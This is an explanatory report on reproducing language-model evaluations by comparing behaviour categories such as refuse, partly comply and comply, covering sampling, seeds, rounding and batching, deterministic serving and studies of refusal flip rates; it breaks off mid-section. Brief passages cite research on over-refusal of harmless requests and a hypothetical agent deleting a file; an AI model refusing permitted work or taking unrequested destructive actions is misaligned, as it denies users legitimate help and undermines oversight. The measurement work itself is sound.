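# Reproducing language-model evaluations by category of behaviour instead of exact output

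## What can be reproduced in a language-model evaluation

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation, the output. An evaluation measures how a model behaves. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts, score or sort the outputs, and summarize the results in a few numbers. Running the evaluation again usually produces different text, so anyone checking the numbers has to decide what, short of identical text, would count as the same result.

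Consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call by the US standards institute NIST for comments on a draft guide by the end of March 2026. One workable approach is to compare what the outputs do instead of their wording. Evaluators define a few behaviour categories, such as refuse, partly comply and comply, assign every output to one of them, and compare the categories across runs.

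### How a model produces its output

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

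p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A routine called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the step repeats with the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay fixed while the temperature changes:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
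|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in this example it chooses "look up order" at every temperature. A sampling decoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number and takes the token whose interval contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.70 falls just past the interval for "look up order", so the model escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, that interval is longer, and the same draw selects "look up order". Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

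The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at temperature zero. Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it.

The "random" numbers used in sampling come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, but only if the model, the full input, the decoder and the numerical environment are also the same. Users of a hosted model control only some of these, and even greedy decoding can return different texts because of how providers run their hardware.

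A single different token can change the rest of a response, because every later token depends on it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still include a great many ways to write the same refusal.

### The parts of an evaluation

A second evaluator has to match the exact wording of the prompts, the version of the model, and the model's settings (temperature, seed, any top-k or top-p limit, and maximum output length).

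Other software assembles the model's full input from the prompt and any standing instructions or retrieved documents, sends it to the model, retries after errors and reads the reply. This software is easy to overlook, but if it fetches a different document on the second day, the model receives a different input even though the evaluator typed the same prompt. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, also counts as part of the setup the hardware and the "ancillary" software, meaning the operating system and libraries that the investigators use but did not write.

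The grader, which may be a rule, a program, another language model or a person, assigns each output to a category. The last component is the summary statistic, most often a percentage. As NIST points out in presenting its report AI 800-3, a percentage can describe how the model does on a fixed set of prompts or estimate how it would do on the larger population of similar prompts. A second evaluator who does not know which was meant cannot tell whether a new set of prompts would fairly test the original figure.

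The parts are worth listing because they set expectations for the results. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) presents a framework for measuring how well experiments in language processing repeat. Belz argues, roughly, that different results are to be expected when the listed properties differ, but may indicate a problem when the properties are the same. A longer list makes the test stricter, but Belz concedes that there is not yet an objective basis for deciding which properties belong on it.

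### Reproduction and replication

A sceptic can regrade the stored outputs of the original run with the published grader and recompute the percentages, or send the prompts to the model again and grade the new outputs. These checks need different names because they test different things.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. In many cases, the National Academies expect reproduced results to match the originals almost bit for bit. They treat replication as a matter of degree, so it may not be possible to judge it as a pass or fail.

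Where a fresh run of a language model belongs is open to some argument. One could call the prompts the input data and the model the code, and then the fresh run would be an attempt at reproduction. But the thing under study is the model's behaviour, and the outputs are the observations of it. A fresh run gathers new observations, much as a second survey does with an old questionnaire, so it fits better under replication. On this reading the main terms are as follows:

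- Re-grading applies the published grader again to stored outputs, without running the evaluated model. It is a form of reproduction.
- Regeneration runs the evaluated model again on the same prompts to obtain new outputs.
- Category-level replication regenerates the outputs under the same protocol and finds the same categories, or the same category rates, within a stated tolerance.
- Exact reproduction gets the same output text back, character for character. It is a realistic aim only where the evaluator controls the conditions of the run closely enough to make it a recomputation.

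Re-grading is the easier check, but repeated scores may still differ. Belz measures their spread as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for small samples. When the outputs and all listed properties are the same, Belz counts a spread below about 12% as good for human evaluations and below 1% as good for automatic metrics. It is therefore fair to expect nearly identical scores from a program, but not from a panel of people.

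From here on, this report uses "reproduction" and "replication" as the National Academies define them. Other literature often swaps the two meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found different groups using the words "in utter contradiction with each other". Some fields draw no distinction, some use the words as the National Academies later did, and some reverse them. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces much of the confusion to a clash between computing and laboratory science. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, which he thought a clerk could judge. In analytical chemistry, reproducibility meant the precision of a method across different laboratories, staff and equipment.

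The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. In 2020, it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means that another team got the result with the original authors' materials, whereas one from 2021 means that the team built its own.

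Some work on language models still swaps the terms "replicability" and "reproducibility". In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) propose judging replication by distributions of results. They use "replicability" to mean that the same data, code and model give the same reported results, and "reproducibility" to mean that the same model gives similar findings on new data. They note that the National Academies use the terms differently. Checking which materials a study reused is safer than relying on its title.

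### Five levels of agreement

Once new outputs exist, "the same result" can mean several things. Gundersen separates three degrees: the same outcome, the same analysis of a possibly different outcome, and the same interpretation of a possibly different analysis. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) uses two strict measures, agreement of the raw text and agreement of the answer that software extracts from it. Belz adds separate measures for labels, scores and findings. Together these distinctions give five levels, listed here from strictest to loosest.

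| Level | What two runs must share | Published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character of the output | Total agreement rate over raw outputs (Atil and colleagues) |
| Identical extracted answer | The option letter, number or label that software reads out of the text | Total agreement rate over extracted answers (Atil and colleagues) |
| Same category for each prompt | The behaviour category, prompt by prompt | Cohen's κ for two runs, Krippendorff's α for more (Belz) |
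| Same category rates | The percentage of outputs in each category, within a tolerance | Coefficient of variation (Belz) |
| Same conclusion | The finding in words | Share of system pairs ranked the same way (Belz) |

Suppose a user asks a model to write a doctor's note for a day off work, with no doctor involved. In one run the model outputs "I can't write a medical note that no doctor has issued." In the next it outputs "Sorry, but forging a certificate isn't something I'll help with." The two outputs share almost no words, so the runs do not match on text. As is common with such requests, there is no option letter or number to extract, so the second level does not apply. Both outputs decline the request and supply nothing the user asked for. A grader that defines refusal this way puts both under "refuse", so the runs match on category.

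Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two outputs belong to the same category. A third run might open with exactly the words of the first and then add that such notes usually give the clinic's name, the dates of absence and a signature. A grader could reasonably put this output in a different category, partial compliance. A change of category between two runs of the same prompt is called a flip.

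A result can be reproduced at one level of the table and still fail at a looser one. Identical texts receive identical categories only if the grader is repeatable, and a human or language-model grader may sort the same text differently on two days. At the loosest level, reproduction also depends heavily on how the finding was phrased. The finding "The model refuses most of these requests" still holds if the refusal rate falls from 62% to 51%, but "The model refuses at least 60% of them" fails if the rate falls from 61% to 59%, even though most people would say those two rates agree.

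### An invented example

The calculations in later sections need a common set of numbers, and the following ones are invented. An evaluator writes 200 borderline requests, meaning requests that a sensible assistant might answer, refuse or answer in part. The evaluator sends each request to one model five times and so collects 1,000 outputs. The grader assigns them as follows:

| Category | Outputs | Share |
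|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 620 | 62% |
| Partly comply | 140 | 14% |
| Comply | 240 | 24% |

Very different models can produce these totals, including the 620 refusals. One model might refuse 124 of the requests all five times and never refuse the other 76. Another might refuse 180 requests three times in five and the remaining 20 four times in five. All the variation in the first model's refusals is between prompts, since whether it refuses depends only on the request. Nearly all the variation in the second model's refusals is within prompts, among repeated outputs to the same request.

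The difference matters when someone repeats the evaluation with only one output per request. The first model would refuse the same 124 requests again, but the second could refuse about 62% in both runs even if many individual results changed. At the extreme, two single-output runs could each contain exactly 124 refusals but have only 48 refused requests in common (124 + 124 − 200 = 48), so the results would differ on 152 of the 200 requests.

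## Why the same prompt returns different text, and when it need not

Once two runs of the same prompt differ by one token, the text that follows usually differs too, so the causes to look for are those that can change a single token. Sampling can do this by design, because it chooses tokens at random. Even with greedy decoding, rounding errors in the model's arithmetic can change a token, and those errors depend partly on what else the server is doing at the time. Hosted services add other causes that users can't see or turn off.

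### Sampling

When two runs have produced the same text so far and each draws its next token independently, the chance that they draw the same one is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ p_i². In the customer-service example at temperature 1, that is 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or about 0.47. At temperature 0.5 it is about 0.76. Ordinary prose is more predictable because many tokens only complete a word or a stock phrase, so 0.9 is a more generous assumption. Even then, the chance that all 500 tokens of a medium-length answer match is 0.9^500, or about 1 in 10^23. At 0.99 per token, it is still below 1%.

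Hydari and Iqbal note that a shared seed removes this cause only if both runs make the same number of random draws in the same order. A busy server can break that condition when several requests draw random numbers from one stream, because another request may take the number that this one would have received.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. For each candidate token, SGLang computes a noise value from the request's own seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and the scores are first divided by the temperature, each token is chosen with exactly the probability given by the sampling formula. The choice still varies with the seed, but other people's requests no longer affect the random draw.

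A seed also fixes only where the random stream starts. Resuming an interrupted run exactly also requires the position in the stream, which is easy to lose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, demonstrated the problem in a test environment for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools. A fixed script, not a language model, made the tool calls, and the environment made some of them fail at random. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored each saved copy in a new process with the correct seed, and compared what followed with the original run. The saved copies were identical byte for byte, but the continuation differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of calls failed, and at 20 when 20% failed.

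Five restored copies of the same state nevertheless agreed with one another every time, because all five had restarted the stream from the beginning. The original run had already used part of it. Saving and restoring the position in the stream removed every difference from the original run. Comparing only fresh repeats with each other would not have revealed the fault, so an evaluator needs to make at least one comparison with the original run.

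### Rounding and the size of the batch

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so it ought to return the same text every time. It often does not, because computers round.

A computer usually stores a number with a fixed count of significant digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in shuffled orders.

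Each token's score comes from a long series of such sums. Many models do this arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight binary digits of each number. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. A score of 20.06 is rounded to 20.0 and a score of 20.07 to 20.125, so a tiny change in the sum can move the stored score by 0.125.

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the operations that produce a model's output almost never add the cores' results in whatever order the cores happen to finish. The lab therefore considers it mostly wrong to explain differences in the order of addition between two runs of the same prompt by the cores' timing, though this is a common explanation. In the lab's demonstration, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand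 times and returned exactly the same bits each time.

The post attributes the differences to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, as a batch. A large batch gives each core enough work to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum across several cores and adds their partial totals. A split sum rounds differently from an unsplit one.

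The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. The server is deterministic in a narrow sense, since the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, would give the same outputs. But users can't control each other's requests, so the result looks random to them. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

### When a rounding error changes a token

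Most rounding errors don't change the text, because the leading token is far ahead of the rest. They matter when the top tokens are nearly tied. With two candidate tokens, changing the gap between their scores by a small amount δ changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Under greedy decoding, the same change can switch the chosen token only in the 0.5 case.

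Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this by recording token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They took ten questions from a standard multiple-choice test and ran each with other randomly chosen questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They repeated every setting 50 times, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei processor. They stopped each comparison at the first token where any run diverged, so that the compared probabilities all followed the same preceding text.

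About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% changed by as much as 5%. The large changes were in the middle of the range (0.1 to 0.9 according to the abstract, 0.2 to 0.8 according to the detailed analysis), and variation was negligible near 0 and 1. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the range, so the pattern comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. This pattern was much the same on all four processors and in models of one family ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

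If this holds more widely, models differ in stability mainly because some have more near-ties or write longer answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could estimate the risk from a single run by counting the tokens with middling probabilities, though they have not yet shown how well this predicts changes in the text. They also point out that the fluctuations matter when the decoder samples, because they change the probabilities it samples from.

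Two greedy runs are more likely to diverge the longer the output is. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of diverging at each token. The chance that they produce identical outputs is 0.999^500, or 61%, for 500 tokens and 0.999^5,000, or 0.7%, for 5,000 tokens. The constant rate is a simplification, because the real risk is concentrated where the top tokens are nearly tied, but it shows why models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are especially hard to reproduce.

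### Experiments with greedy decoding

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd token, the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8.

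No answer in these counts appeared more than 78 times, so fewer than 8% of randomly chosen pairs can have been identical. In the constant-risk model above, that corresponds to a divergence rate of at least 0.26% per token, more than twice the rate assumed there. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one prompt on one model.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems under greedy decoding. They used twelve configurations, combining batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, two or four GPUs, and two types of GPU. On the same prompts, one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters varied by up to 9% in accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens in response length across configurations.

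The number format strongly affects how often the same model's outputs diverge. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its outputs diverged somewhere when the arithmetic used bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format, which keeps about 24 binary digits. The divergences in the 32-bit format also tended to come later in the text. Four GPUs generally produced more variation than two, and NVIDIA's A100 produced slightly more than its L40S.

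The two studies disagree about batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. Both may be right, because their set-ups differed. Fu's group used a single GPU and changed the neighbouring prompts, while Yuan's group compared whole configurations of two or four GPUs. Still, an evaluator should not assume that any particular batch size above one is safe.

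Yuan's group also checked whether sampling hides the effect of rounding. They sampled several answers to each problem, averaged the accuracy, and compared the averages across six configurations. In bfloat16, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on the 500-problem set with four answers per problem, and 0.6 to 1.7 points on a 30-problem competition set with sixteen answers per problem. Some of that spread is sampling noise, but the spread was usually smaller in the 32-bit format, so rounding seems to contribute too.

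These effects can persist even when a model runs on one's own machine. vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, sets the size of its working memory according to how much GPU memory is free when it starts, which affects how it groups requests. The order of additions can therefore change between two launches on the same machine, even with no outside users, as *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) notes in explaining its own greedy runs.

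The serving program also affects the results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared serving programs on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, holding the model files, hardware, prompts and decoding settings fixed. Results differed between programs, and substantial differences remained at a temperature of 0.7. Anyone trying to match another evaluator's text therefore needs the name and version of the serving program as well as the model's name.

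### Hosted services

A user who reaches a model over the internet usually cannot choose the GPU, the number format or the batch. To measure the effect, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues ran 4,104 experiments with eight models and five providers in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, all using greedy decoding at temperature zero and a fixed seed. The hosted models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models running locally. In tasks with several turns or retrieved documents, one model produced no exact matches in 50 runs.

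A gap like this could come from the models as well as the servers. Rover's group ran a further, partly controlled experiment to separate the two, and concluded that the cause was the complexity of the providers' production systems, not cloud hosting itself. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (October 2026) supports that conclusion with a better-controlled comparison. Eight senders sent prompts to one dedicated server at the same time, with protection against batch effects switched on and then off and everything else unchanged. Whether the open-weight model's output was reproducible depended only on this setting.

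The same study found that a hosted model's outputs were more consistent within a day than between days. When the researchers sent prompts to Gemini 3.8 Flash through two Google services, the probability that two outputs differed was 0.01 to 0.09 within a day and 0.18 to 0.52 across two days. The model's identifier stayed the same, and the researchers could not see what had changed, but providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Repeating a prompt within a few minutes can therefore make a service look more reproducible than it is.

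Seeds give limited help on these services. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted no seed at the time of the study, and that DeepSeek R1's online service ignored the temperature setting. Even providers that accept a seed may promise only to try to honour it. With each reply, some providers return a "fingerprint", a code meant to show when their system has changed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this code changes often and that a seed does not guarantee full reproducibility. The guidelines advise researchers to record seeds and fingerprints anyway, and to archive the raw outputs.

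Setting the temperature to zero also does not guarantee identical output. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), warns that even at this setting "results will not be fully deterministic". *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested two providers with 690 calls in which a model had to give a pass or fail verdict. Some of the calls forced greedy decoding by setting top-k to one. The verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed between runs.

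Tamba reports that Anthropic has deprecated the temperature setting for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and treats it as no longer available for making runs repeatable. Users of these models cannot request greedy decoding by setting temperature to zero, so they have no direct way to turn off the variation that sampling introduces.

### The case for insisting on identical text

Identical text may still be achievable for open-weight models, because the causes above are mostly engineering choices. Thinking Machines Lab argues against accepting them as unavoidable.

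Exact reproduction has advantages over any looser standard. Checking it requires only a byte comparison, with no grader, tolerance or statistics. If the texts match, any figure that a deterministic program computes from them will match too. If an evaluator has fixed the prompts and seeds in advance, a second party can also confirm that the published outputs came from the stated model and that nobody picked favourable ones from several runs.

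A mismatch is also more informative on a system that normally repeats itself exactly, because one changed character means that something in the set-up has changed, perhaps the prompt template or the model file. On a noisy system, the effect of the same change could pass for ordinary variation. Fu and colleagues cite work that compares outputs to detect when a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model, and noise makes such checks harder.

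Exact replay is even more useful for studying rare outputs. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, an investigator will want to reproduce that run, change one detail of the prompt and see whether the behaviour persists. Without exact replay, the investigator may need thousands of new runs to see the behaviour again.

To get the same text from the same prompt, engineers mainly either fix the order in which numbers are added or keep more digits so that the order rarely matters.

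Thinking Machines Lab kept the order fixed by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that the sums for one request follow the same order at any batch size. The lab had to rewrite three operations. For normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the model, each core can handle one row by itself. For matrix multiplication, the software can use a single layout for every input size, even where another would be faster. This reduced speed by about 20% compared with the standard library.

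Attention, the operation in which the model draws on earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant. Its sums run over all the preceding text, and a long text must be split among cores to finish quickly. Standard software sets the number of pieces and divides the text evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250, but the boundaries move when a batch needs fewer pieces. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size instead. If each piece holds up to 256 tokens, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With all three operations rewritten, the model gave the same answer to the Feynman prompt in all 1,000 runs.

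SGLang adopted these kernels and added the seeded sampling described earlier. LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode by sending one prompt in batches of different sizes, mixing short and long prompts in one batch, and batching prompts that shared an opening passage. One of the shared-opening tests gave up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials with the mode off, but every test gave only one distinct output with it on. An evaluator could run the same tests before relying on any such system.

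Yuan and colleagues kept more digits in the calculations. Running everything in a 32-bit format roughly doubles memory use and running time, so they built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each block of parameters to 32 bits just before using it. Both methods make rounding errors much smaller but do not fix the order of the additions, so in a few cases where two tokens score almost equally, the choice between them can still change from run to run.

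| Method | Agreement in the developers' tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 1,000 of 1,000 outputs identical | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short outputs |
| Deterministic mode in SGLang | One distinct output in 50 trials of every test | 34% more time on average, with most cases between 25% and 45% |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 2.2% of outputs diverged across configurations | About twice the memory and time of 16-bit |
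| LayerCast | Under 3.4% of outputs diverged across configurations | 34% less memory than full 32-bit |

The first two rows date from September 2025, and the 34% average covers the two faster of the three attention programs that LMSYS tested. A year later, Didenko and colleagues still put the speed penalty for deterministic serving at roughly a third. That is a large penalty for a company serving millions of users but a small one for an evaluator who needs a few thousand outputs, so speed alone is a poor reason to give up on exact reproduction when the model is open-weight.

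Limited support for models and hardware is a better reason for caution. When LMSYS published its figures, the deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and it worked on at most two GPUs when they split the calculations within a layer. *The Silent Hyperparameter* warns that it is often impossible to switch off every feature that disturbs the arithmetic without abandoning the serving program.

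Batch-invariant kernels repeat their results on the same kind of GPU with the same software, but a second laboratory may have neither. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system meant to guarantee the same results on different kinds of GPU. The paper attributes LayerCast's remaining mismatches to the order of additions inside matrix multiplication, and its slowness to the full 32-bit copies that the processor must read for every token. In the developers' own tests in vLLM, ReproFuse handled 1.17 to 3.1 times as much text per second as the best earlier method.

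Pakhomov and Nijkamp replayed an agent's calls to its model on a server they controlled. All 34 responses matched the originals bit for bit, as did both of the complete episodes they tried. They then sent repeated requests to a model hosted by another company, at temperature 1.0 and with a seed supported on a best-effort basis, and none of the four comparable pairs matched.

Four pairs is a very small sample, and the replies carried no fingerprint, so the service may have discarded the seed. The sample was small partly because an agent's output becomes part of its next prompt, so once one step changes, the later steps no longer have the same input. Of the 56 calls in the regenerated episodes, 52 came after the episodes had diverged from the originals. For a long task on a hosted service, exact reproduction usually fails within the first few steps, which leaves little to compare.

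### What an identical replay leaves open

A successful replay confirms only one sample from one configuration. In the invented evaluation of 200 borderline requests, the less consistent model refuses most requests about 60% of the time. If an evaluator fixes the seeds and collects one output per request, an exact replay will return the same result for all 200 requests. The evaluator can't tell from this match that other seeds would have given different refusals, or that the refusal rate for a typical request is 60%.

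Greedy decoding does not remove the problem, because the output then depends on the configuration. In the Feynman experiment, ordinary batching led to one birthplace phrase 992 times and to the other 8 times. A batch-invariant server always returns the same phrase, but when the two are nearly tied, a different GPU or number format could make it always return the other. Scores can vary for the same reason. Two laboratories could each run the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a deterministic system, reproduce their own outputs exactly, and still report accuracies several points apart.

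The configuration that reproduces text exactly may also be one that few people use. People who use the model through a hosted service get sampled text from a server whose batches change. If the evaluation is meant to describe what they see, outputs from a specially prepared deterministic server are indirect evidence. Setting the temperature to zero makes the evidence even less direct when the service normally samples, and Didenko and colleagues relay a statistical objection that it can also bias the estimate.

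Replay also cannot detect a mistake that both runs share. A badly worded prompt will produce the same misleading output each time, and a faulty grader program will assign the same wrong category.

The kind of reproducibility needed depends on the claim. Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate claims about what happened in one particular run from claims about the distribution of outcomes. An investigator who wants to show that a certain document caused an agent to delete a file in a certain run needs to replay that run exactly, with only the document changed. Alternatively, enough repeated runs with and without the document can support a more general claim. Showing that a model refuses 62% of borderline requests requires many outputs, but the evaluator doesn't need to reproduce any particular one.

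## How much steadier categories are than wording

With a repeatable grader, categories should agree at least as often as wording does, but replicating by category is only worth the trouble if they agree much more often. Researchers have measured the difference for multiple-choice answers and refusals.

### Multiple-choice answers at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions and ran each task ten times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. They report two total agreement rates: the percentage of questions for which all ten outputs are identical as raw text, and the percentage for which software extracts the same answer from all ten. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" match only under the second rate. Neither rate depends on whether the answer is correct.

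The figures below come from models that were current in 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's systems, but they show how far the two rates can diverge. Each prompt in these runs began with three or five solved examples.

| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "ruin names" (pick the funniest edit of a band or film name) | 0% | 95.2% |
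| GPT-4o, putting three objects in order | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o answered each of the 250 "ruin names" questions ten times. It did not produce ten identical texts for any question, but it chose the same answer every time for 238 of them. Its texts were just as unrepeatable in college mathematics, where its answer changed at least once for half of the questions. An evaluator therefore can't infer from unstable wording how stable the answers will be, and has to measure both on each task.

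GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated itself more than GPT-4o in mathematics but was much less accurate, with a median accuracy of 38% against 69%. Across the tasks, longer outputs had lower agreement on both measures, as expected if each extra token is another chance to diverge. The answer rates depend somewhat on the extraction software, which had many hard-coded rules.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025), the version published at a workshop that December, reports the same headline figures and puts more emphasis on the models being hosted. That emphasis seems right, because when the team ran the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, on its own GPUs without the usual serving optimizations, the results were deterministic.

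Full agreement over ten runs is a demanding standard, and each added run makes it harder to meet. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 95% of the time, independently in each run, the chance that N runs all give that answer is 0.95^N. That is 90% for two runs, 77% for five, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. The model is equally stable in all four cases, so agreement rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

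The zeros in the text column are also weaker evidence of varied wording than they seem. Even if every question had one text with a 50% chance of appearing in each run, all ten runs would produce that text for only about one question in 1,000.

### Refusals under greedy decoding

Refusals are closer to the behaviour categories that an evaluator of open-ended requests would use. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, some disguised with unusual characters. They used greedy decoding, and another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. When they reran a model under the same conditions, 12 to 58% of the responses were identical byte for byte, but 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

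How much stability a flip rate of 4.3% shows depends on the refusal rate. If a model refuses 95% of requests, two unrelated sets of verdicts would disagree on only 9.5% of them (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so 4.3% would be modest evidence of stability. At a refusal rate of 50%, unrelated verdicts would disagree half the time, and 4.3% would be strong evidence. The study included both kinds of condition but gives a single range for all of them.

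Zhang and colleagues also tracked the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. They report in the main text that rerunning a condition moves this gap by 0.01 to 0.06 (1 to 6 percentage points), but in an appendix they give 0.010 as the largest movement across a repeat. The two figures appear to describe different comparisons. The smaller one comes from single repeats, while the larger range covers four to eight runs per model, and the difference between the highest and lowest results grows with the number of runs. If results are normally distributed, the average spread across eight runs is about two and a half times the spread across two. That would raise 0.010 only to about 0.025, so some of the runs behind the larger range were probably noisier too. The larger range is the better guide for planning a replication.

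*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, tests whether attaching a blank image to a request makes a model refuse more often. The team sent 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests to four hosted models at temperature zero, with and without the image, and later collected the responses again in a separate job.

| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, blank image attached |
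|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12%, then 10% | 63%, then 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12%, then 13% | 46%, then 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11%, then 11% | 34%, then 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16%, then 15% | 13%, then 14% |

No rate moved by more than three points. The team also ran an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in three separate jobs, and it refused 51%, 54% and 53% of the text-only requests. This is a harder test because a rate near 50% can vary the most between runs.

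Two things limit the evidence from the hosted models. The team collected both sets of responses within about two days in August 2026, so the figures don't show whether the rates would hold for weeks or months. In a later check, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned exactly the same text for all 200 requests, so its rates may have stayed the same only because its text did. If so, they are no evidence that categories are steadier than wording.

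### Prompts that change category

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found much more instability. He sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds at each, for 20 configurations per model and 70,080 responses in total. A language model sorted the responses into refuse, partly comply and comply. Depending on the model, the responses to 18 to 28% of the prompts fell into more than one category across the 20 configurations.

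Larsen also measured how evenly the responses to each prompt were split. If n_c is the number of responses in category c and N is the total number of responses, the stability index of a prompt is

SSI = max_c(n_c) / N

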